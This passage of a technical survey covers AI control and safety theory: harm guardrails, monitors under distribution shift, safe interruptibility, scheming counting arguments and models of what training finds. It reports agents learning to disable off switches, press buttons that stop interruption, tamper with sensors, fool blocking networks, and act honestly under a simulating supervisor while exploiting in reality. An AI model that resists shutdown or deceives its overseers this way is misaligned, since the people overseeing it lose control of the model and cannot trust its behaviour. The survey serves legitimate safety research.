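When the data come from a randomized experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate how likely each person was to receive the treatment and reweight the data accordingly. Jin and Egami then prove only that any harm above α vanishes as the data grow, provided that either the model of who gets treated or the model of the outcomes becomes accurate.

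Weights can correct for known differences between past and future cases, but not for changes made by an agent that has learned what the monitor flags. If the 99 examples are i.i.d. and the agent's new sabotage comes from a distribution at distance d from theirs, the chance of missing it can rise from 5 percent to 5 percent plus d. Developers must then estimate a distance again, and this one depends on how an adversary behaves.

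### A bound on harm without i.i.d. data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) rely on a prior instead. They design a guardrail that uses many theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm. The guardrail blocks the action if a cautious but plausible theory gives harm too high a probability. The proofs assume realizability, which means that the prior gives the true theory a nonzero probability.

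For i.i.d. data, the guardrail uses the harm estimate of whichever theory has the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and gives a 20 percent chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 0.3 and gives 50 percent. The products are 0.12 and 0.15, so the guardrail uses 50 percent, which is too cautious but safe. If the true theory has the highest posterior, a rival can have a higher product only if its probability of harm is higher.

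With enough i.i.d. data, the true theory almost surely gains the highest posterior and keeps it. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the guardrail can be dangerous before then. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and puts the chance of harm at 50 percent, while a rival theory has a posterior of 0.9 and puts it at 10 percent. The guardrail then uses the rival's 10 percent.

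An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because what it sees depends on what it does, and it acts differently as it learns. The true theory may then never gain the highest posterior. But by the earlier result about misleading data, if its prior is w, its posterior has at most a δ chance of ever dropping below δw. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If

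α < δw

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list forever. The highest probability of harm given by any theory on the list is then never below the true one.

To test this, Bengio and colleagues simulated an "exploding bandit". An agent chooses among ten arms, each of which has some of ten possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and the agent has to infer the list from the rewards it receives. If a single reward is too high, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start.

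For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, so α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At the start, all the posteriors are equal, so the theory ranked nth holds 1/n of the combined posterior of the top n. With such a small α, the guardrail keeps all 1,024 theories, and an action has to look safe under all of them. With α = 0.1, it keeps only ten, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, so the true theory has about a 1 percent chance of being among them.

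Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all theories. The theorem therefore gives 95 percent confidence only for values of α at which the guardrail lets the agent do very little.

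The guardrail often overestimated harm even at larger values of α, where the theorem gives no guarantee, but most of these overestimates were for safer arms. For arms with a 50 percent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

The conflict between safety and usefulness would probably be worse outside the simulation. If the true theory had a prior of one in a trillion, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent finds loopholes in a neural network that estimates these probabilities.

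Their method does offer some protection against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when sensors record it. The two make the same predictions until the sensors fail, and after that the data fit the second theory better, even though it is wrong. If α is small enough, both theories are likely to be on the list until the first failure. If tampering is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

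### Retraining on data the model has changed

An agent's data also change because people respond to the agent. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, argues that performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

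Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data after developers deploy a model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means that similar models lead to similar data. Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced. Retraining converges to a single stable model, one that is the best fit to the data it produces, if

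ε < γ/β

where γ is the smallest curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast its slope changes with the parameters or the data.

For example, suppose a model predicts a single number, developers measure its squared error, and the data average 1 plus k times the prediction. The sensitivity is then the size of k, and γ equals β, so k has to be between −1 and 1. Each round of retraining sets the prediction to the average of the latest data. Starting from 0 with k = 0.5, the predictions are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With k = 1.2, they are 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, growing without limit. A prediction of −5 would be accurate, since 1 − 6 = −5, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

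The theorem needs all of its conditions. If the loss function is smooth and convex but has no minimum curvature, retraining can swing back and forth forever, however small ε is. Neural network losses aren't even convex in the network's parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to populations whose response also depends on their current state, for instance because some groups learn about a new model sooner than others.

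Developers can sometimes stabilize retraining when feedback is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty with weight c on the squared size of the predictions, which changes the stability condition to |k| < 1 + c. With k = 1.2 and c = 0.5, the predictions settle at about 3.3, but the data then average 5, so the predictions are still a third too low. This error may not matter to a site that only ranks videos, because it leaves the ranking unchanged if feedback is equally strong for every video.

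Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10 percent of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10 percent per round, leaving about a tenth of it after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add new data in the same proportions, cutting the gap to a tenth eventually takes ten billion times as many rounds.

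These results assume unlimited data and perfect training in each round. With finite samples, rare kinds of text can disappear from the data by chance, and training on the model's own output won't bring them back. Hardt also assumes that human text keeps the same distribution, which is doubtful if people pick up habits from the models they use.

### Systems that learn to change their own inputs

A stable model doesn't always have the lowest loss. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2t when the model predicts 0.5 + t. The stable prediction is 75 percent, which matches the coin's actual probability. But a prediction of 83 percent has a slightly lower squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. It is overconfident, since the coin then lands heads 77 percent of the time, but it makes the coin less random and so easier to predict. Ordinary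 retraining doesn't find this prediction because it treats each round's data as fixed.

Some learning algorithms do find such options. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. A system that predicts clicks on a news site can improve its score by predicting better or by making the readers more predictable, perhaps by driving away those with varied tastes.

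Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for each is 0, but if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting close to 0, because gradient descent adjusts the model only to reduce the current error. With the same loss function but population-based training added, the models often failed. Population-based training trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, so a model that had made its own later rounds easier scored well and was more likely to be copied.

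In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. An agent that maximizes only its reward in the current round should always defect, but some Q-learning agents learned to cooperate with their future selves, even though their designers had set them to ignore future rewards. This setting therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affect its readers' interests. Population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger changes in those interests, and larger changes in the readership for the same accuracy. They built these effects into the simulation, so it shows that the choice of algorithm can amplify them but doesn't measure how strong they are among real readers.

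A possible remedy is to rotate the models among several copies of the environment, so that no model benefits from the changes it made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender. Developers can also recreate the problem without population-based training. If a company tries several versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users return most often after a month, it favours versions that change their users' habits, even if each version was trained only on immediate ratings.

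## Results proved for tables of values and one learning algorithm

The learning algorithm also affects whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions when people interrupt it during learning. Most theorems about this concern tabular methods, which keep a table of values. A neural network instead uses function approximation, in which one set of parameters produces all the values.

### One interrupted step

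*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has a reason to stay indoors. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't treat an interruption as evidence about what people want.

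In a simpler version, the robot earns 0.9 for each step it stays indoors and 1 for each step it goes out or stays out. People can make it go back in, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, going out and staying out is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in forever is worth 1.8.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s. When the robot takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, both algorithms move the entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

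Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

Q-learning target: r + γ max Q(s′, b) over all actions b

Sarsa target: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot takes next

Suppose the table is already correct for a world without interruptions, so staying out is worth 2 and going back in is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The robot goes out, earns 1, and someone sends it straight back in. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, whichever one the robot took, so its target for going out is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the entry doesn't change. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and with α = 0.1 the entry falls from 2 to 1.95. If people interrupt more than about 22 percent of the robot's outdoor steps, Sarsa's value for going out eventually falls below 1.8, and the robot learns to stay in.

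Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour it carries out. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about the best policy while following another. Orseau and Armstrong also give a modified version of Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa. Its update target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when people have made the robot do something else.

### A button that sometimes has to fail

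The proof for Q-learning assumes bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed, and a finite MDP in which the robot can get from any state to any other. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own choices become greedy, meaning that it almost always takes the highest-valued action. Its values then converge to those of the best uninterrupted policy.

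Endless exploration conflicts with a reliable off switch. If people always sent the robot in as soon as it went out, it would never learn what staying out is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore interruptions with a probability that falls towards zero. In one of their schedules, a robot on its nth visit to a state explores at random with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with the same probability, so it tries each of its m actions with probability at least 1/(mn). The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound, which guarantees that the robot tries every action infinitely often. If both probabilities fell as 1/n, the corresponding sum would be finite, and the robot might stop trying some actions.

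On this schedule the robot still ignores one interruption in 100 after 10,000 visits to a state. These slow schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and a faster schedule may work when interruptions are rarer. But the robot must keep trying every action, including the ones people would most want to stop, which is tolerable only because the proof also assumes that the robot can recover from every mistake.

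Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an uncomputable agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. Safe interruptibility therefore doesn't require a table of values, although this proof assumes unlimited computation instead.

The definition also depends on learning to act optimally. This is often impossible when several agents learn at once, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is so close that braking might cause a crash. Bob's car learns to follow closely, which stops Adam from braking.

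El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a condition on each update instead. Given the current values, the state and the actions, the next update must have the same distribution with or without interruptions. Q-learning meets this condition if each agent observes the others' actions as well as its own. One could check the condition in a system that never converges, which makes it more useful for real training. But interruptions still affect which entries the algorithm updates most often, and they note that this can influence which of several equilibria the agents reach.

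### The gridworld experiments of 2017

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction in *AI Safety Gridworlds* on neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Both the networks and the tasks were tiny by current standards, so these experiments are now dated.

In their off-switch test, an agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50 percent chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable this cell by stepping on a button, which makes the route four steps longer. The direct route takes 8 steps, so it earns 42 points if the agent gets through and about −100 if the cell holds it, an average of about −29. The route over the button always earns 38.

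Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts a policy directly. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicted. But this result required a small change to Rainbow's code so that it recorded the move the agent actually made. When the agent chose to move left, the interruption replaced that move with a move up, which kept the agent in place. If Rainbow had recorded "left" instead of "up", it would have learned that moving left from that cell often fails, and Q-learning does respond to where actions lead.

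The number of steps in Rainbow's updates also mattered. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps, then adds an estimate of the rest. Some of those steps may be forced, which makes the method partly on-policy. Leike and colleagues avoided this by using only one step.

A test in which the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal showed the effect of longer sums. The whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random. With one-step updates, Rainbow drank it, because Q-learning values actions as if the agent could still follow the best policy afterward. This property makes an agent ignore interruptions, and it also makes the agent ignore damage to itself. With three-step sums, or with Sarsa's update, Rainbow learned to walk around the whisky.

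Both networks did badly when the map changed. Leike and colleagues trained them to reach a goal beside a lava lake, then shifted the lake's edge by one cell. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, while standing still for the whole episode would have scored −100. Some agents ran into the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall. Convergence theorems cover only states that the agent keeps visiting during training, so they don't apply here. A network still produces a value for every new state, even if it has little basis for one.

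### Objectives that separate when people modify actions

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. They extend the MDP with a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is just the policy's own probability of choosing a. In a modified-action MDP it can be anything, and it may depend on the whole policy, for example if a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it proceed.

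Several objectives lead to the same optimal policies in an ordinary MDP but to different ones here. An algorithm that simply looks for the policy with the highest total reward takes every modification into account. Q-learning looks for a solution to

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, b)]

P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as it would be without modifications. Sarsa has two natural extensions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's policy, much as Safe Sarsa does, and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so its values reflect future modifications but not the effect of modification on the current choice. In some problems its equations have no solution, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

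Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies (which compare whole policies by their total reward) are both on-policy but can behave differently from each other.

Langlois and Everitt show this with a supervised task. The agent chooses between a simulation and the real task, and gets the other one 10 percent of the time. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points. The last column below gives each learned policy's average reward under these rules.

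| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour in the supervised task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere, gets caught | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in simulation, exploits in reality | 2.7 |

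The algorithm that earns the most reward deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. The convergence theorems apply only to tables of values, and even in these small tests, some runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between using the off-switch button and avoiding it.

### Why the convergence proof fails for a network

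An update to a table changes one entry, but an update to a network can also change the value it is using as a target. Suppose a robot receives no reward anywhere, so every true value is 0. A model with one adjustable parameter, w, assigns the value w to entering a room, 2w to cleaning it and 0 to leaving. The parameter starts at 1. Each time the robot enters, someone sends it out before it can clean. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning's target for entering is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update raises w by 8 percent, which also raises the next target. After 100 interrupted visits, w is about 2,200. In a table with the same starting values, the entry for entering would have settled at 1.8, still above the true value of 0.

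If nobody interrupts, the robot cleans the room, the episode ends, and the update for cleaning cuts w by 40 percent. One uninterrupted visit offsets five interrupted visits but not six. Orseau and Armstrong's conditions allow the share of interrupted visits to approach 100 percent, so a learner with this model can satisfy those conditions and still diverge.

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the cause the "deadly triad" of function approximation, off-policy learning, and bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate towards another. Q-learning ignores interruptions because it bootstraps from the best action instead of the executed one, so it already combines off-policy learning with bootstrapping. Giving it a neural network adds function approximation.

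Values can diverge, but they do not always. Rainbow learned the off-switch task, though Leike and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 to keep its values from diverging.

A network can also generalize wrongly from interrupted cases to uninterrupted ones. If people always call the robot in when it rains, the network has to estimate the value of working in the rain from what it learned on dry days. If it has learned to stay in when it rains, it may also stay in on cloudy days, when nobody would have interrupted it.

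### Policy gradients and language-model agents

Developers mostly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

The mathematics gives part of the answer. Let g(s) be 1 in states where people interrupt and 0 elsewhere, and let π_int be the policy they impose. The agent then executes

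g(s) π_int(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a | s)

A policy-gradient update uses the gradient of the logarithm of this probability. When g is 1, the network's parameters don't affect the probability, so the gradient is zero. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) concludes that an intervention acts as a mask, so the agent learns only from the steps it chose itself.

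But those steps include the ones before the interruption, and the discounted reward that follows them depends on the interruption. If the warehouse robot goes out, gets sent back and then stays in, its discounted total is 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.45. Staying in throughout earns 1.8, so the update makes going out less likely. For the same reason, the update makes the agent more likely to press a button that prevents the interruption, as happened with A2C. Masking the forced steps therefore isn't enough to make a policy-gradient method safely interruptible.

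In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used this kind of mask to train simulated drones with PPO. They masked overridden steps when updating the policy, but not when updating the critic, a network that estimates future reward. The overrides in training came at random times regardless of what the drones did, so the drones could not learn to avoid them. But people usually interrupt an agent because of what it is doing, which makes avoidance possible.

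The drones in Conrad and colleagues' experiments relied on memory, and an override left that memory in an unusual state. Putting the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one raised the collision rate by 4.6 percent. Resetting the memory after the override made things worse. It helped considerably to give the policy a signal when it was overridden, along with the action it would have taken. With the best design, there were 74 percent fewer collisions after control returned to the drone. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports a similar loss of performance in language models, which rush to finish and become less accurate when told to hurry partway through a problem. Neither result shows that an agent has learned to resist interruption.

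Avoidance does appear in a newer experiment with neural networks. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a simulated lunar lander with an emergency stop that carried no penalty. When they recorded each stop as the true end of the episode, the agent still learned to avoid stops and mostly failed to land because, they explain, an agent can't collect any more reward after the episode ends. They recommend recording a stop as a truncation, so that the update still includes the estimated value of the next state. For the warehouse robot, an outing that someone cuts short would count as 1 under the first method and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 under the second. As with Rainbow, whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on how developers record them.

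Language-model training often has no value estimate to fill this gap. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt and rewards each attempt as a whole. The update applies only to text the model wrote, not to the output of its tools. Suppose half the attempts ask a user before deleting files, the user stops them, and they earn 0. The other half delete the files without asking and earn 1. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the attempts that asked less likely, including the question.

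Developers could discard interrupted attempts, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to bias learning. If a risky shortcut works half the time and people stop it the other half, only the successes remain, and the shortcut seems better than a careful method that works 90 percent of the time. Leike and colleagues mention another option, which is to continue the interrupted episode in a simulation. If the simulation is accurate, the agent could then receive the reward it would have earned.

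*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) put language-model agents into the 2017 off-switch test. Agents that learned from reward alone, and agents that only reasoned step by step, took the 12-step route that crosses the button. Claude agents that also received danger warnings and reflected on their experience found the 8-step route that avoids it. This shows that a language model can learn to leave an off switch alone when it is warned that tampering is dangerous. The experiment doesn't test policy-gradient training, and an agent that avoids the button because of a warning isn't indifferent to interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. A closer test would interrupt a language model throughout reinforcement learning, vary how the training records the interruptions, and measure whether the model learns to avoid being interrupted.

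Current guidance relies less on what the agent learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. Such a mechanism doesn't need a convergence proof, but the agent can still learn during training to avoid triggering it. Langlois and Everitt cite a case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a neural network meant to block its dangerous actions.

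## Infinitely wide networks and other models of what training finds

A convergence theorem for a table of values identifies the values that learning ends with. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its training data in many ways, and these solutions behave differently on new inputs. To predict which solution training will reach, researchers need a model of training.

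### Counting the functions that fit

A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training because doing so will help it pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting schemers. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them, whereas a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well. More of the possible high-scoring systems are therefore schemers than not, and other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more persuasive, in which the many ways to become a schemer are only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight.

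Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in the AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalize to problems they haven't seen, although real networks do. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training data can give any of the 19,999 answers to each remaining problem, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 such functions. One picked at random would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems right.

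Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere by rewarding them for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent of test cases right, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent. Counting functions therefore correctly shows that the training data leave behaviour on new inputs open, but it gives a badly wrong prediction of that behaviour. A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), states that the more numerous outcome is likelier only if there is no strong reason to expect the other. Gradient descent's bias towards some functions can be such a reason.

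This reply doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against it. The AI Optimists post nonetheless puts the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. A commenter also pointed out that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training, and on any test it recognized, whatever its goal. Good test scores are therefore not evidence against scheming in the way they are against overfitting.

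### Counting programs or parameters

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments, objected that such arguments should count programs or parameter settings, never functions, because a simple function has far more implementations than a complicated one.

Suppose a program is a string of 20,000 bits, and any bits it doesn't need can take any value. If a program for addition needs 1,000 bits, 19,000 are left over, so 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ strings implement it. A table of the 992 training answers needs about 14,200 bits, which leaves 5,800 to determine everything else. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorize by a factor of more than 10³⁹⁰⁰, so this count correctly predicts generalization.

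Whether it also predicts scheming depends on how much code a schemer needs. A program that takes whatever goal the leftover bits encode may be shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, but deception needs code for planning that honesty doesn't. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger measures simplicity by code length, and complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about how training selects for it. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size network, and nobody has counted the parameter settings that would make a language model a schemer. The power-seeking theorem about training-compatible goals ignores how many parameter settings produce each goal.

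In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many parameter settings of small image classifiers give each pair of training and test accuracies. Each of the roughly 76,000 weights in their basic network was either +1 or −1. They couldn't check every setting, so they used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and favours accuracy pairs it has rarely visited. How strongly the walk must favour a pair for all pairs to be visited equally often shows how rare that pair is.

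| Training images of digits | Test accuracy of a typical network that fits them | Test accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would get 10 percent right, so a typical network that fits the data does generalize. But gradient descent finds networks that generalize better, and the gap shrank with more data in most of the tests. Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks differ from ordinary ones, whose weights can take any value, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close for a large model.

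### Why an infinitely wide network keeps its random features

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved in 2018 that very wide networks, under a common scaling of their weights, train like a much simpler method. A small network with n hidden units shows why. Unit i multiplies the input x by a weight wᵢ and then by a second weight aᵢ, and the output is

f(x) = (a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x + … + aₙwₙx) / √n

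The weights start as independent random numbers with a typical size of 1. The terms partly cancel because their signs are random, so dividing by √n keeps the initial output at a moderate size.

Suppose training has to raise the output for x = 1 from 0 to 1. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that raises the output, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. A typical weight needs to move only 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 with 10,000 units and 0.0005 with a million. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function in each unit, but their weights shift by similarly small amounts.

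Because the weights barely move, the output changes almost exactly in proportion to them, and a straight-line approximation made at the start stays accurate throughout training. In this approximation, the effect of training on input x on the output for another input x′ depends on

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all the parameters θ. This is the neural tangent kernel. In the small network it is an average over the hidden units, so as n grows, it approaches a value that doesn't depend on the random start. It also stays fixed during training. Apart from its initial output, the trained network's prediction for x′ is then a weighted sum of K(x, x′) over the training inputs x. This is a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of how similar a new input is to each training input.

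A network's features are the values its hidden units compute. During training, each feature changes by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the network's width. In the infinite-width limit, the features therefore keep their random initial values, and training changes only how the network combines them.

This limits what the theory can show about learned goals. An agent in the kernel limit may run to the coin as if it wanted it, but training can't have built an internal representation of coins that wasn't there at the start. So we can't use a theorem about this limit to determine whether training gives a finite network such a representation. Pretraining in this limit also can't improve the features for later fine-tuning, and language models depend on that improvement. Greg Yang and Edward Hu made this objection in 2021 and showed that other scalings preserve feature learning at infinite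 width. If we divide the small network's output by n instead of √n and raise the learning rate to match, a typical weight has to move by about 0.5, however wide the network is. The kernel then changes during training, which makes the limit much harder to analyse.

The kernel limit correctly predicts that wide networks can reach almost zero training loss from a random start, even though their loss functions aren't convex. It predicts accuracy less reliably. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported in 2019 that the kernel limit of a convolutional network was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the finite network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Corrections for finite width let the kernel change a little during training, but they don't account for the large changes in a language model's features.

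### Training as Bayesian sampling

Another model treats training as sampling from a Bayesian posterior over parameters, with the distribution of the random initial weights as the prior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this "likely false" for real networks. One reason is that gradient descent converges fastest along the steepest directions, so even around a single solution its results are distributed differently from the posterior. They find it more plausible that the probability of training reaching a given region of good solutions is roughly proportional to the region's volume.

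In line with this, an image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose deliberately trained to generalize badly occupied a smaller volume than a normal one. They also estimated a chance of about 1 in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like a small trained language model. They don't know how close these estimates are to the truth, so the comparison between networks is more informative than the numbers.

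Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a Bayesian posterior shifts between solutions as data accumulate. With n data points, the posterior concentrates around the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within c of the minimum shrinks like c^λ as c approaches zero. For a single parameter w, a loss of w² gives λ = 1/2 and the flatter loss w⁴ gives λ = 1/4. A solution therefore counts as simpler when its parameters can change more without raising the loss much.

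*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.05 and a λ of 10, and the optimal policy has no regret and a λ of 60. After 1,000 episodes, their free energies are about 119 and 414, so the posterior favours the simple policy. After 100,000 episodes, the free energies are about 5,100 and 690, so the posterior favours the optimal policy. The preference switches at about 9,100 episodes.

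To test whether ordinary training behaves similarly, the researchers trained a network with REINFORCE to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the others. Training typically went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. Over 25 runs, the complexity averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages.

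The middle policy persisted for a long time, although a better one existed. A developer who stopped training then would have had an agent that seemed to have the goal of reaching the corner. In an earlier experiment where the cheese was always in the corner during training, agents kept going to the corner after researchers moved the cheese. The theory explains this well, because both policies have zero regret on such data, so the simpler one has the lower free energy however much of the same data the agent sees.

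Elliott and colleagues point out that alignment guarantees usually assume training gets close enough to a safe optimal policy. Their formula implies that training can favor a misaligned policy if that policy is simple enough for the amount of training. They also suggest that gathering resources might be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to separate tasks, but their experiment doesn't test this.

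The theorem assumes that the network can represent an optimal policy and that no possible run earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. A deterministic grid can satisfy this, but an environment where luck affects the return may not. The formula is also asymptotic, and the link between the posterior and gradient descent remains unproved. Plateaus alone are weak evidence for that link, because gradient descent can also slow down wherever the slope is small. The rise in complexity was a more specific prediction, and it was observed. But a posterior can shift to a distant solution as soon as the data make it more probable, while gradient descent has to find a path there, so developers can't use the formula to predict how long a bad policy will last.

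### Students that outperform their teachers

People may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Collin Burns and colleagues simulated this in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2. The student outperformed its teacher on a variety of tasks, which is called weak-to-strong generalization, but it did worse than when it trained on correct answers.

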